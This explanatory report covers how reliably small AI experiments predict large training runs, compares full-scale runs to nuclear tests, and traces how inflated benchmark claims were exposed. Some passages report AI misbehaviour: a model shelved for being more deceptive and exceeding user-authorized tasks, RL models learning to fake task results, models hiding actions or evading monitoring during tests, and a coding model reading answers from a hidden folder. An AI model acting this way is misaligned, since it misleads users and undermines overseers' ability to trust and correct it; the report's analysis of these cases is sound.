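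Measuring both models' loss on a third text makes the numbers comparable, but the result then depends on which text the researchers choose. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) give an example in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, using two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama, and a benchmark of questions about short passages. When they plotted benchmark scores against loss on C4 text, RedPajama looked like the better training corpus, but C4 looked better when they plotted the same scores against loss on computer code.

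Developers therefore compare corpora by benchmark scores. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested how often small models' scores identify the better corpus for a larger model. The team trained 1,050 models, covering 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and 25 corpora, with three random starting points for each combination, though they stopped many of the repeat runs early. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better billion-parameter model, judged by the average score on ten benchmarks.

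Experiments with models of 150 million parameters identified the better of two corpora about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so about 60 choices were wrong. Some of those mistakes probably mattered little because the two corpora were nearly equal. Scores also varied between runs that differed only in their random starting point, with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points.

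The team also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to results at several sizes and extrapolating. None did better for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one size. Fitted curves can be used to predict that one corpus will overtake another, which a ranking at one size cannot, but noise in the fits seems to have canceled out that advantage.

Some benchmarks are much more useful than others for these decisions. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that a benchmark works best when scores differ widely between models and change little from one saved version of a model to the next. The paper also replaced the usual scores with bits per byte, a measure of how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A small model that fails every difficult problem may still assign the correct answers a higher probability than another model does.

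| Benchmark | Right choices using the usual score | Right choices using bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0% | 76.7% |

These figures compare models of 150 million parameters with models of 1 billion. With the usual scores, choices based on the two mathematics benchmarks were no better than chance.

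The improvement in mathematics is less useful than it looks, because the second column uses bits per byte for the large models too, which measures the probability they assign to the right answers rather than how many problems they solve. Magnusson and colleagues used a similar measure on the small models only and tried to predict which large model would solve more problems. Their predictions were right about 80 percent of the time for HumanEval and another programming benchmark, but stayed close to chance for two mathematics benchmarks.

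A choice that works well at 1 billion parameters may also not work well in a much larger model. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit from carefully filtered text because they can absorb so little, while large models may do better with more text of lower average quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on it many times. They did not test this, and their models were small.

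### Forecasting scores on individual tasks

Forecasting a score is harder than choosing the better of two options. Lourie, Hu and Cho reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

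The 39 percent figure depends partly on the definition of a predictable task. A task counted as predictable only if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A sudden improvement can follow a smooth S-shaped curve, but researchers who have only the flat early part cannot tell when the rise will come.

The same task can also behave differently from one experiment to another. The team compared ten tasks used in both the earlier study and DataDecide, and found clear differences in three. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. The studies used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

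Better measures can also make large-scale results somewhat easier to predict. Heineman and colleagues used models of up to about 1 billion parameters to predict the results of a 13-billion-parameter model. The forecast for GSM8K was off by 38.6 percent with the usual score and by 5.9 percent with bits per byte. For MMLU, the error fell from 4.3 to 0.4 percent. Bits per byte reduced the error on 73 percent of the 30 benchmarks but made some forecasts much worse. On SQuAD, a reading test, the error rose from 7.6 to 27.8 percent.

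Lourie and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by keeping the training data fixed. Models with equal loss should then have similar abilities, so researchers can choose the design that reaches a given loss with the least compute, without forecasting performance on any task. This is a good way to improve a model, but a laboratory cannot use it to predict what the large model will be able to do. The method also excludes experiments on data, where Patel and Han found the larger gains.

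### Extrapolating reinforcement learning

Scaling laws for reinforcement learning are newer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the problem (a GPU is the usual kind of AI chip). Their models practiced mathematics problems whose answers software could check. The researchers fitted the share of correct answers, R, to an S-shaped curve:

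R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share before this training, and A is now the ceiling that the share approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

On this curve, a method that leads early can fall behind as compute increases. In an invented example, two methods start at 20 percent correct and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50 percent and makes half its gain by 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60 percent but takes 3,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. At 1,000 hours the first leads by 35 percent to 30. The two are level at 5,000 hours, and at 10,000 the second leads by about 51 percent to 47.

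Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals in real runs. Small batches did better early but reached a lower ceiling than large ones. Letting a model write answers of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but improved the final result. A laboratory that compared only the early scores would have chosen the worse setting both times. Fitting the curve can avoid this mistake because it estimates the ceiling separately from the speed.

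The team's largest test fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and the measured results closely followed its prediction up to 100,000. A larger model also stayed close to a curve fitted to its first 16,000 hours when training continued to 45,000. Three repeats of one recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so the method cannot reliably separate two recipes whose ceilings differ by less than that.

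This is a much easier test than predicting a large model from a small one, because each forecast extended a run of the same model by a factor of only two or three. The team also had to leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run, when results were too irregular to fit, and some methods became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours. Researchers would therefore learn very little from a five-minute experiment in this kind of training.

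The forecasts also covered only new problems from the same collection the models had practiced on. In runs with small batches, scores on those problems kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stopped. A laboratory could therefore forecast scores accurately and still be wrong about whether the model was getting better at mathematics in general. Khatri and colleagues left laws covering model size and the amount of RL data to future work. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) addresses the related problem of how best to allocate the compute that generates a model's practice answers.

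### How far the tests reach

The table lists these predictions roughly from most to least reliable. Some of the gaps in compute are based on the assumption that training text grows in proportion to model size.

| Prediction from small runs | Outcome | Gap in compute tested |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a well-tuned design on the same data | Accurate | 64 times in public; at least 10,000 times in OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 |
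| Better of two corpora, by average benchmark score | About 80% of choices right | About 44 times |
| RL results later in the same run | Close, for stable methods | 2 to 3 times |
| Size of a new optimizer's advantage | Fell from 1.4 to 1.1 times | About 85 times |
| Size of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM | Grew from 8 to 29 times | Very small models only |
| Usual scores on individual benchmarks | Errors from 0.2% to 38.6% | Not given; 13 times the parameters |

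The gaps in scale differ so much that the ranking is partly a matter of judgment. RL would probably rank lower if anyone had published a test across a 100-fold gap. Choices between corpora might rank higher with better measures, since Magnusson and colleagues got more than 80 percent of these choices right on five benchmarks with 0.01 percent of the target compute.

Almost all public tests are run far below the scale of commercial models. Each billion-parameter run in DataDecide used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, and training Chinchilla in 2022 took more than 800 times as much. The whole DataDecide project used about 820,000 GPU-hours, which a company with 100,000 of the same GPUs could complete in a little over eight hours. The largest laboratories can therefore run far better tests of whether small-scale results hold at large scale than any university can, but they publish few of the results.

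## Is the largest training run the equivalent of a nuclear test?

A laboratory can't fully check the results of its small experiments until it trains the large model, so a full-scale run partly serves the same purpose as an explosive test in a weapons program. The two cost similar amounts, and runs much larger than any a laboratory has done before can be as rare as tests in a young nuclear program. But staff can monitor a training run and stop it to fix problems, which is impossible during an explosion.

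### Cost and number per year

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a rare public figure for the size of current training runs, saying that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, repeated the statement the same day. Outsiders had assumed that the models used much more. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report from 凤凰网, adds that many of the models were far below the threshold, and that Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research.

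A rough calculation turns the figure into money. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

The training run costs about $140 million, and 100,000 chips would finish it in 29 days. A simple underground nuclear test could now cost a similar amount, more than $100 million. Most of the year's Claude models probably cost less than such a test to train once, although the largest may have cost more. The estimate leaves out all the experiments beforehand. By Denain and Wu's estimates, all of OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 together cost about $480 million.

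The number of runs per year depends on which runs one counts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines 13 base models (models that have been pretrained but have not gone through later training stages) that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022. That is about three a year, compared with 1.5 a year for American explosive nuclear tests from 1945 to 1948, when there were six in four years.

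Most of those models did not go much beyond their predecessors. Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. The only exception between them was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Developers would therefore usually find a fault within months if any base model can reveal it, but a fault that appears only in a model well beyond earlier ones could stay hidden for years.

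### What staff can see during a run

An explosive test takes months or years to prepare and is over in an instant. In a training run, much of the wait comes after it starts, and staff receive information throughout. The software computes the loss at every step, so staff can compare it with what they expected from smaller runs. They also track the gradients, which give the direction and size of the adjustments to the parameters.

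At regular intervals the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and of the optimizer's records. If the loss suddenly jumps, staff can stop the run and go back to a checkpoint from before the jump. They can then lower the learning rate, skip the text that seems to have caused the trouble or correct the code, and start again from there. They lose only the work since that checkpoint:

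cost of a fault ≈ time from its start to its discovery × cost of the run per unit of time

In the example above, 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day. A fault that staff notice after 12 hours wastes $2.4 million, while one that corrupts the model unnoticed for three weeks wastes about $100 million, roughly the cost of a nuclear test. Checkpoints therefore protect well against faults that raise the loss quickly but offer little protection against other faults.

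Many problems of scale have obvious symptoms. Patel and Han list several that appear as models and computer clusters grow and runs get longer. Gradients can become enormous or shrink to almost nothing, chips can run out of memory or of capacity to exchange data, and training can become too slow to finish. They argue that much research on model design has gone into removing these obstacles, so its main contribution was to make larger runs possible.

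The closest nuclear parallel to the largest training run is the start of Hanford's first large reactor, because its operators could respond when the power fell. In the Castle Bravo test explosion, by contrast, the designers learned of their error only when it was too late to do anything about it.

### Kimi K2

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, encountered a serious instability while preparing Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025. Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 32 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters for each token. Moonshot wanted to train it with the Muon optimizer, which had enabled models to learn more from each token than AdamW did in earlier experiments.

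The instability was in the model's attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others. For every pair of tokens, the layer multiplies two lists of numbers, a query and a key, to get a score, and a higher score means more weight. If the parameters that produce the queries and keys keep growing, the scores grow as the product of the queries and keys. Nearly all the weight can then fall on one token, and the parameter updates can become so erratic that the loss jumps or training collapses.

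Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes how the first sign came in a medium-sized trial run of a model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active at a time. The attention scores quickly passed 1,000. Staff added a rule that checks the largest score, S, after each adjustment. If S is above 100, the software shrinks the parameters behind the queries and those behind the keys. In the simplest case, it multiplies both by:

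√(100 ÷ S)

If the largest score is 400, the factor is one-half. Halving both the queries and the keys cuts the score to a quarter, which brings it back to 100.

In the full-scale run, the scores rose to the limit early and came down on their own after about 30 percent of the training. The loss had no sudden jumps over 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot did not publish how long the fix took to develop, but staff had it ready before the large run began. Outsiders learned of the problem and the fix from the report, after the model was finished.

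By the usual formula, Kimi K2's pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or $4 million at the rates assumed above. The trial run used more than seven times as many active parameters as the largest models in Wen and colleagues' comparison of optimizers. A laboratory that tested only up to the scale of that comparison might have first encountered the instability in its most expensive run. It would still have had a good chance of recovering, since the problem is visible in the scores before the model fails.

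### GPT-4.5

OpenAI had both technical and commercial trouble with GPT-4.5. In *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a recorded discussion from April 2025, the company's staff said that they had prepared for about two years and begun the run with some problems unresolved. Several faults that seemed unrelated turned out to have one cause, a bug in a basic function for adding numbers in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The bug was hard to trace because it occurred so rarely. The team kept the run going while it searched for the cause, and correcting the bug fixed all of these faults.

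The staff judged that the model met its technical goal, an improvement over GPT-4 equivalent to about ten times as much effective compute. It is less clear when they realized that the improvement would be worth less than they had hoped. In November 2024 The Information reported that some employees found the new model, then code-named Orion, a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. OpenAI released the model more than three months later, on 27 February 2025.

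GPT-4.5 was also expensive to use. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, an earlier model. In mid-April it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July, because the new GPT-4.1 offered similar or better results on many tasks at a much lower price. The announcement came less than seven weeks after GPT-4.5's release, but about two years after the project began.

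Pretraining had lowered the loss as intended. The commercial problem, which the loss curve would not have shown, was that OpenAI's reasoning models offered a different way to improve performance. These models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and OpenAI had released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. Nuclear weapons designers could at least assume that a bomb with the planned yield would still be wanted when it was ready.

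### Low loss and high capability

Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 show how far loss and ability can diverge. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, used OpenAI's own loss data alongside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these values:

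| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four models and beat GPT-4o by 10 points. But o3 beat GPT-4o by 22 points, though the two had almost the same loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

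Reinforcement learning explains much of the difference. It taught o1 and o3 to work through long problems, notice mistakes and try again. Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, before this training begins. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and the later stages as letting it use that knowledge.

Other changes happened at the same time, so the faster progress can't be attributed to RL alone. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier use of RL, models that write out their reasoning and more computation when answering all arrived within a few months. Three of its four measures showed faster progress from then on. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training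 has not focused on such restricted conditions.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much models improve when their loss stays the same. The study took 19 reasoning models with published parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their capability scores to:

score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The value of c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best models of this type were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that pace would remain even if loss stopped falling. Release date is a proxy for everything that improved over the period, not only RL. The result may not apply to the largest companies' models.

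Pretraining may still have been useful, because OpenAI did not give GPT-4.5 the kind of reasoning training that produced o3, and a better base model might have gained more from that training. According to Faisal, Kaplan treats loss as a lower bound on ability because later training can greatly improve a model with a given loss. A good pretraining loss is closer to a successful trial of a weapon component than to a measured yield.

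In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss curve in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and suggested using such measurements to agree on common limits. Companies would not cross a limit until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. A limit of 0.89 would have ruled out training GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

Kaplan supports sharing the data but doubts that loss would work as the only limit. A company could make its measured loss worse without making the model any weaker. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss but could be excellent in every other way. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to another of Kaplan's objections, that limits on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on RL, which has its own safety problems.

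### OpenAI's flat loss curve

The curve that Pachocki published also shows pretraining results over several years, which outsiders rarely see. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI measured all the models on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training.

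Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to these results. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR estimates it at between four and ten, depending on the method of fitting.

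These measurements are public, but the reason for the long flat stretch is not. In November 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed new model since GPT-4o in May 2024. gw (2026) builds on such reports in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research to much more compute all at once.

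The timing fits this explanation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together, and the curve bends around then. The gap of five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 is also long enough for another large run of three or four months. gw offers this as the best explanation so far but does not claim to know that it is true.

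A flat curve could also have been partly deliberate. OpenAI released cheaper models during those years and put much of its effort into reasoning. If a company reaches the same loss with less compute and uses the rest for RL, its loss curve stays flat while its products improve. Outsiders can't tell from the published losses how much of the delay came from failed runs rather than this change of priorities.

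Another possibility is that AI had begun to speed up the research. METR had found signs of this at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's curve as further evidence that progress is accelerating. But Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. That suggests AI's largest effect on pretraining research was still ahead, although AI may already have helped with smaller advances.

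The shape of the curve might also be partly an artifact of measurement, a concern Ord raised. Newer models train more heavily on code, so a test made of code could exaggerate their progress. OpenAI also admits that it used only a small amount of test data. Ivanov's results weaken the objection about code, because models that predicted code well also tended to predict web text well, and the choice of text made little difference to the main result.

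GPT-4o also used a newer tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, than GPT-4 did. If a tokenizer produces longer tokens, each is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. Without a correction, the curve would understate the progress between the two models. This could make the early part of the curve look too flat, but it would not by itself explain a steep fall that began two years later.

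Anthropic's curve helps distinguish between these explanations. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. A problem or choice specific to OpenAI best explains its flat stretch, but faster progress at both companies suggests a shared cause as well, such as more compute or help from AI.

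If gw is right, OpenAI's staff would have seen the first sign of trouble within weeks, when a large run fell behind the company's forecasts. Correcting the problem still took about two years. A loss curve can show that a run is going badly without showing why, so staff may have to test many possible causes, some of which appear only in another large run.

Outsiders had little chance of noticing that the loss was nearly flat. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's capability scores started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when its reasoning models arrived, so users saw faster progress during the same period. In early 2026, the loss began to fall quickly, but capability indexes showed no matching change. In a research note that Techkoll describes, METR's staff suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional tokens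 when answering, which affects benchmark scores but not pretraining loss.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI found a different kind of problem in GPT-6.1 Astra while preparing to release it. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the release, which was planned for October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

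OpenAI said in its statement that the model had failed internal tests, while the description of the model's behavior comes from the newspaper's reporting. Staff knew about the failure before the public did, but it is unclear how long before. Developers had access to the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 18 November, a little over seven weeks after the report.

OpenAI may be slower to correct such a fault than the seven weeks suggest. gw guesses that GPT-6.2, or an internal model with the same pretraining, had already produced the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI published in early September. If so, OpenAI had finished pretraining the replacement before it shelved GPT-6.1. It would then have needed only to complete or repeat the later stages of training and test the result. A laboratory that also had to repeat pretraining would probably need several more months.

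RL is a plausible source of faults like these. An RL environment is a set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. If the scoring rewards a model for appearing to finish a task, the model can learn to fake its results, and its rewards will rise as if it were improving. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of these environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. There is no public evidence that flawed environments caused the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra.

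### Where each kind of fault appears

The cases suggest how early a laboratory that looks carefully can expect to find different kinds of fault.

| Earliest stage that usually reveals it | Kind of fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Small runs | Badly chosen settings, clearly inferior designs | Poorly tuned AdamW |
| Medium-sized trial runs | Instability that grows with scale | Attention scores in Kimi K2 |
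| The full-scale run | Rare software faults, a loss above the forecast | The PyTorch bug in GPT-4.5's run |
| The finished model | Unwanted behavior, too little benefit for the price | GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-4.5 |

Which problems staff can find before the largest run depends on where they look. Moonshot found its instability early because it tracked the attention scores as well as the loss. OpenAI might have caught GPT-4.5's bug beforehand in a trial that ran the same code on the same kind of data for long enough. The length of a trial can matter as much as its size, as it did with the xenon effect.

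A full-scale training run doesn't reveal every mistake. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If a laboratory drops the method after a small trial, the full-scale run will still go as forecast, because the forecast also leaves the method out. The laboratory is likely to discover the mistake only if it tries the method again at larger scale or a competitor gets better results.

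A fault in the finished model is the closest AI equivalent of a failed nuclear test, since it appears after the laboratory has paid for the run. But it is easier to study, because a nuclear test destroys the device, while a laboratory can copy a finished model and test it thousands of times, or go back through its checkpoints to find when a behavior began. If the fault came from reinforcement learning, staff can keep the base model and repeat only the later training.

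Laboratories can find some of these faults sooner by running alignment tests on checkpoints during RL. Small models are less help, because they may be too weak to cheat in a flawed environment where a stronger model will learn to. The tests also become less reliable if a model can tell that it is being tested or hide what it is doing. Kaplan therefore wants companies to measure directly how well their models can evade monitoring. According to Faisal, Kaplan also wants them to let outside auditors check the results inside the company.

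## Are inflated claims about AI models exposed sooner?

Outsiders can catch a false claim in a company's announcements about its models only if the company gives them something to test. The company's leaders, who have to judge what their own staff report, can order any experiment they can afford.

### Five public claims

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, the head of a small startup, announced Reflection 70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with additional training, and called it the world's top open-source model. Anyone could download its weights (the model's parameters). The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports that by 7 September Shumer was blaming outside testers' poor results on an upload error. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, found that Reflection performed worse than the Llama model it was based on. IBM notes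 that Shumer apologized five days after the announcement.

The download had shown within days that the claim was wrong, but the disclosures over the next month didn't settle whether it was a mistake or a fraud. Shumer gave selected testers private access to another copy, and Artificial Analysis got better scores from it but could not confirm which model it was testing. Users found signs that the service sometimes passed their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, who had supplied the training data and ran the service, denied this and published the data and code about a month after the launch. He blamed a bug in the scoring code, according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024). Correcting it lowered the score on the MATH benchmark from 79.7 to 70.8 percent and slightly raised two other scores. Sceptics replied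 that a month was long enough to train a new model that fitted the story.

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Willison's *Llama 4* quotes the company's announcement that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, is a website that shows visitors answers from two unnamed models and ranks the models by the visitors' votes. The score put Maverick second. Within two days of the release, testers were reporting that the model did much worse elsewhere.

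On 8 April LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons. It said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. The customized model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the standard version ranked 32nd by 12 April. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so the number was accurate but misleading. The drop in rank looks larger than the drop in quality because many models on the leaderboard have nearly equal scores.

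Meta denied training its models on test questions. In January 2026 its departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* adds that LeCun had recently claimed almost no involvement with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account may not be first-hand.

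K2 Think is a model with 32 billion parameters from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in the United Arab Emirates and the Emirati technology company G42. On 9 September 2025, they announced that it outperformed reasoning models 20 times as large (MBZUAI and G42, 2025). The technical report, *K2-Think*, supported this claim with a combined score on four mathematics tests, weighted by the number of questions in each (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025).

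Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich published a critique. They found that the model's training data contained about half of the 173 problems in Omni-MATH-HARD, the largest test. The other three tests have 30 questions each, so the leaked problems made up about a third of the combined score. The ETH team also objected that K2 Think had help from other models. One wrote a plan for each question, K2 Think produced three answers, and another model chose the best. Cheng and colleagues describe this procedure openly, but the score belongs to a system of several models. In the ETH team's own tests, K2 Think was no better than other open models of similar size.

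The developers had made this check easy by releasing the weights and code and training only on public datasets. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026), which introduces a larger successor, says the team removed test questions from the new training data and had Artificial Analysis evaluate the model.

Detailed test records can help expose inflated claims, as a case from January 2026 shows. IQuestLab, a Chinese laboratory, claimed that its IQuest-Coder model scored 81.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for models to fix. It also published a record of everything the model had done during the test. Within days, readers discovered that the model had looked up the answer on some problems. The test software had left later versions of each program in a hidden folder, including the one in which a human programmer had fixed the fault. In a Hacker News discussion, the discovery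 was credited to users of X, and one participant said the developers would have noticed the problem immediately if they had read a single output.

IQuestLab had used an outdated version of the test software. AICYBR's *IQuest-Coder-V1* reports that IQuestLab repeated the test with the official version and corrected the score to 76.2 percent, which meant 26 fewer problems solved. IQuestLab's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026) now gives the lower figure. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how independent testers can prevent this fault by deleting later versions of the code before the test starts.

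OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and cited a score of 99.9 percent on a benchmark run by the organization ARC Prize as evidence that artificial general intelligence had arrived. Outsiders had contrary evidence on the day of the launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize got that score with OpenAI's harness, the software that presents the problems to a model and handles its answers. The same model scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's own harness. Both results can be correct, but the higher one measures the model and OpenAI's software together. OpenAI also revised five of its published scores after the launch. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) says the company raised some of them without drawing attention to it.

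| Claim | Date | Time to strong contrary evidence | What outsiders used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection 70B's scores | 5 September 2024 | 2 to 5 days | Downloadable weights |
| Llama 4 Maverick's rank | 5 April 2025 | 3 to 7 days | Published comparisons, downloadable standard version |
| K2 Think's mathematics score | 9 September 2025 | Within days | Public training data, weights and code |
| IQuest-Coder's programming score | 1 January 2026 | Within days | Published test records |
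| GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent | September 2026 | Same day | The benchmark operator's own test |

### Access and speed

The outsiders refuted these claims by running a finished model, comparing two sets of questions or reading a record. These checks take hours or days however long the model took to build, so none of the refutations depended on fast training experiments.

Claims about training methods are harder to check, because outsiders may have to repeat the training or obtain the original data. For example, outsiders without DeepMind's measurements took two years to find the error in its Chinchilla formula.

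The table also makes public exposure look faster than it is, because the table can include only claims that somebody has refuted. An inflated score for a model that nobody outside the company can use would not appear.

Even a public product can be hard to check. In June 2026 several organizations tried to test Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The product refused some of their questions and sent others to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened with every question on the programming benchmark ProgramBench. Anthropic had added these restrictions for safety, but they prevented testers from measuring the model the company had described. Artificial Analysis had run into a similar problem with the private copy of Reflection.

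Openness can also clear a developer of a false accusation. Upstage was one of several companies that South Korea's government sponsored to build AI models from scratch. On 1 January 2026 the head of another startup accused Upstage of deriving its model from a Chinese one, because some of the parameters were 96.8 percent similar. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Upstage held a public meeting the next day and disclosed its entire training record. The accuser later apologized, according to Digital Today.

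Another participant, Naver Cloud, had used part of a Chinese model. On 8 January AJP's *Naver's sovereign AI plan questioned over use of China's open-source technology* reported that the component, which converts images into numbers, came from Alibaba's Qwen. A week later the science ministry excluded Naver from the next stage. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) says the ministry gave the borrowed component as its reason. Public scrutiny helped the state find out what was in the models it was funding.

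### Private trials on a public leaderboard

A company can get an inflated score even on a fair public test if it takes the test many times in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta had 27 unnamed models on LMArena in the weeks before the Llama 4 release. LMArena let developers test several versions without publishing every score. Scores depend partly on luck, so a company that publishes only its best result tends to overstate how well its model performs.

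LMArena calculates scores so that a lead of d points corresponds to:

chance that the higher-scoring model wins a comparison = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of comparisons, and a lead of 17 points about 52 percent. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. The difference was due entirely to chance, yet four other models ranked between the copies. They also submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

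The disagreement is mostly about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a company testing up to 50 versions. They report a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from only 10 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the scores vary. LMArena calculates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as visitors vote on the released model. LMArena also says that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test privately, and that the scores of the identical copies were within their margins of error.

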